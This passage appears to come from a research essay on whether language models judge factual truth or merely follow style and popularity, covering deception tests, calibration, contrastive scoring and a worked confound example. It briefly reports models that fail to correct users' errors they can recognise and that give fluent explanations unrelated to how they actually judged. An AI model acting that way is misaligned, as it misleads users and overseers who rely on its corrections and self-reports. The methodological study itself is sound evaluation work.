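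Tending to believe people can be a good policy outside such a test. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), psychologists think people have this tendency because lies are rare and mostly come from a few prolific liars. If 95% of reviews were honest, someone who believed every review would be right 95% of the time. At the rates in the table, o3 would be right about 74% of the time (0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 59%).

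o3 beat the near-chance accuracy that people usually achieve, but this is weak evidence that it can judge factual claims. It couldn't check whether a reviewer had stayed at the hotel, so it had to rely on the wording and on how plausible the details were. It may also have remembered the reviews from its training text, since the collection dates from 2011. A high score on this test shows skill at reading style, and a test of truth has to rule out that skill as the explanation for a high score.

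### Confidence and challenges

A model's confidence can show which cues it relies on. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models three short texts and asked which of three real people had written each. One text was by a young person who wrote formally, and most models confidently attributed it to the wrong person, apparently because they took formal writing as a sign of age. The study is very small and concerns authorship, but a model that followed the same pattern on factual questions would be highly confident in well-written falsehoods. Overall calibration can hide this, because too much confidence in formal claims and too little in casual ones can cancel out.

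The least accurate and most confident of the six models later gave a fluent, detailed explanation of its mistake, so a model's explanations are poor evidence of how it judges. In an experiment described in Scientific American, models often agreed with people about the credibility of headlines but justified their verdicts by patterns in the language. For the same reason, those justifications may not describe how the models reached their verdicts.

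*Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores statements in a way that removes some of the influence of wording. It uses pairs of introductions, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and the same sentence with "false". We can write the comparison as

log P(statement | introduced as true) − log P(statement | introduced as false).

Both terms contain the same statement, so an unusual name or awkward phrase lowers both probabilities, and its effect largely cancels out. But style doesn't cancel completely. If writers tend to introduce formal sentences as true and casual ones as false, a formal falsehood will still score too high.

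Researchers can also challenge a model after it has answered. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a test that attributes misleading information to a biography in the journal *Nature* and to verified documents. A model with strong evidence for its answer should keep it, while one that follows authoritative wording should change it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often fail to correct a user's mistake even when they can identify it if asked directly. They objected less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook than to a friend. It makes sense for a model to trust a textbook more when it is unsure, but much less sense when it can tell that the claim is wrong.

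A model that defends a claim when challenged is not necessarily judging whether the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented facts, and the models defended the plausible ones through several rounds of argument and used them in later reasoning. A test should therefore compare true and false claims that a model learned in the same way and from equally good prose.

### The tests compared

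The table lists seven tests, what each hypothesis predicts, and the most informative result so far.

| Test | If the model judges truth | If it follows style | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, truth flipped | Prefers the true version | Has no preference | GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true basketball scores and rejected 88% of false ones |
| Same claim, different style | Gives the same verdict when other evidence is strong | Prefers the formal version | Newspapers beat novels 63.9% of the time in training (Li and colleagues), but references and tone hardly mattered in prompts (Wan and colleagues) |
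| Claims settled after the cutoff | Beats guessing and simple rules | Does no better than guessing if the wording gives no clues | GPT-6 Astra's squared error on economics experiments was 0.021, against 0.035 for the best simple rule |
| Most text wrong, other evidence right | Chooses the right answer | Chooses what reliable-sounding writers repeat | Only a partial test, on small models: cross-checks raised the preference for correct solutions from 47.2% to 70.9% (Krestnikov) |
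| Scoring against frequency matching | Gives the truth more probability than its share of the text | Gives it exactly its share if the format is the same | 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against one false rule, where matching gives 50% (Krestnikov) |
| Calibration | Is as confident as it is accurate, in every style | Is too confident about formal falsehoods | Ranges meant to hold 80% of economics results held 75% to 83% in five of six models, with no comparison of styles |
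| Challenge and later reasoning | Keeps true claims and gives up false ones | Gives way to authoritative wording | After light training to play historical figures, Llama stood by 65% of their true beliefs and 14% of their false ones |

The basketball scores are strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on style alone, because a true score and a false one differ only in their numbers. But the true score also appears more often in the training text, so the model may have remembered it without weighing any evidence. Forecasts of economics experiments avoid that problem, and because the answers were numbers, the model couldn't choose them for their polished wording. These forecasts show that a model can extract information about the world from its training text and the experimenters' plans, but not that it can reject what most writers believe.

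The test that comes closest to separating truth from style is one where most text is wrong but other evidence is right. This test also has the weakest results. In Krestnikov's version, the false solutions were only as common as the correct ones. A stronger version would make the false claim more common, put it in better prose, and leave the evidence against it in documents on other subjects. If the model still preferred the true claim, neither popularity nor style could explain that preference.

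### How style alone could produce a score of 80%

An example with invented numbers shows how easily researchers can mistake style for judgement when they test a model. Suppose they collect 1,000 medical statements, half of them true, and take most of the true ones from textbooks and most of the false ones from forums.

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| True | 400 | 100 |
| False | 100 | 400 |

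A model with no medical knowledge that labels every formal statement true and every casual one false gets 400 + 400 = 800 of the 1,000 statements right, so it scores 80%. A second model ignores style, uses medical knowledge to label 60% of the statements correctly, and labels the rest at random. It also scores about 80%, with 600 right from knowledge and about 200 by chance. A third model labels half of the statements correctly from knowledge and uses style for the others. It gets 500 right from knowledge and 80% of the other 500 from style, so it scores 90%.

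As a control, someone who doesn't know which statements are true rewrites each one once in formal language and once in casual language, so style carries no information about truth.

| Model | Original statements | Rewritten in both styles | Formal falsehoods and casual truths in the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows style only | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Knows 60%, guesses the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
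| Knows 50%, follows style for the rest | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The first model's score falls to the level of guessing, and the second's does not change. The third's falls to 0.75, even though it uses style only when it has nothing better to go on. A drop therefore shows that a model uses style, and the remaining score can be used to estimate how much it knows. If a model knows some answers and guesses between two options on the rest, a score of r means that it knows a share 2r − 1 of the answers, as in the BrainBench estimate. For the third model, this gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which is correct. The formula assumes that the model never lets style override what it knows. If it sometimes does, the estimate will be too low, and the researchers should look separately at the claims on which its verdict changed with the style.

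Researchers could save effort by scoring only the 200 misleading statements in the original set, but these may be unusual. A true medical statement in casual language might come from a doctor chatting on a forum, and its vocabulary could reveal that it is true. Rewriting avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same claim. However, it can introduce new clues, for example if the rewriter adds "some people believe" to claims that sound doubtful. A simple classifier that uses only the wording, like the one Namjoo and colleagues built, should score about 50% on the rewritten set. If it scores much higher, the wording still contains clues about which claims are true.

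Rewriting doesn't control for popularity. Suppose most writers are right about 800 of the 1,000 statements. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 80% before and after the rewriting, just like the model with real medical knowledge. To tell the two models apart, the researchers would have to score the other 200 statements separately. The majority-following model gets all of these wrong in either style, while the model with medical knowledge still gets about 160 right if its knowledge doesn't depend on what is popular.
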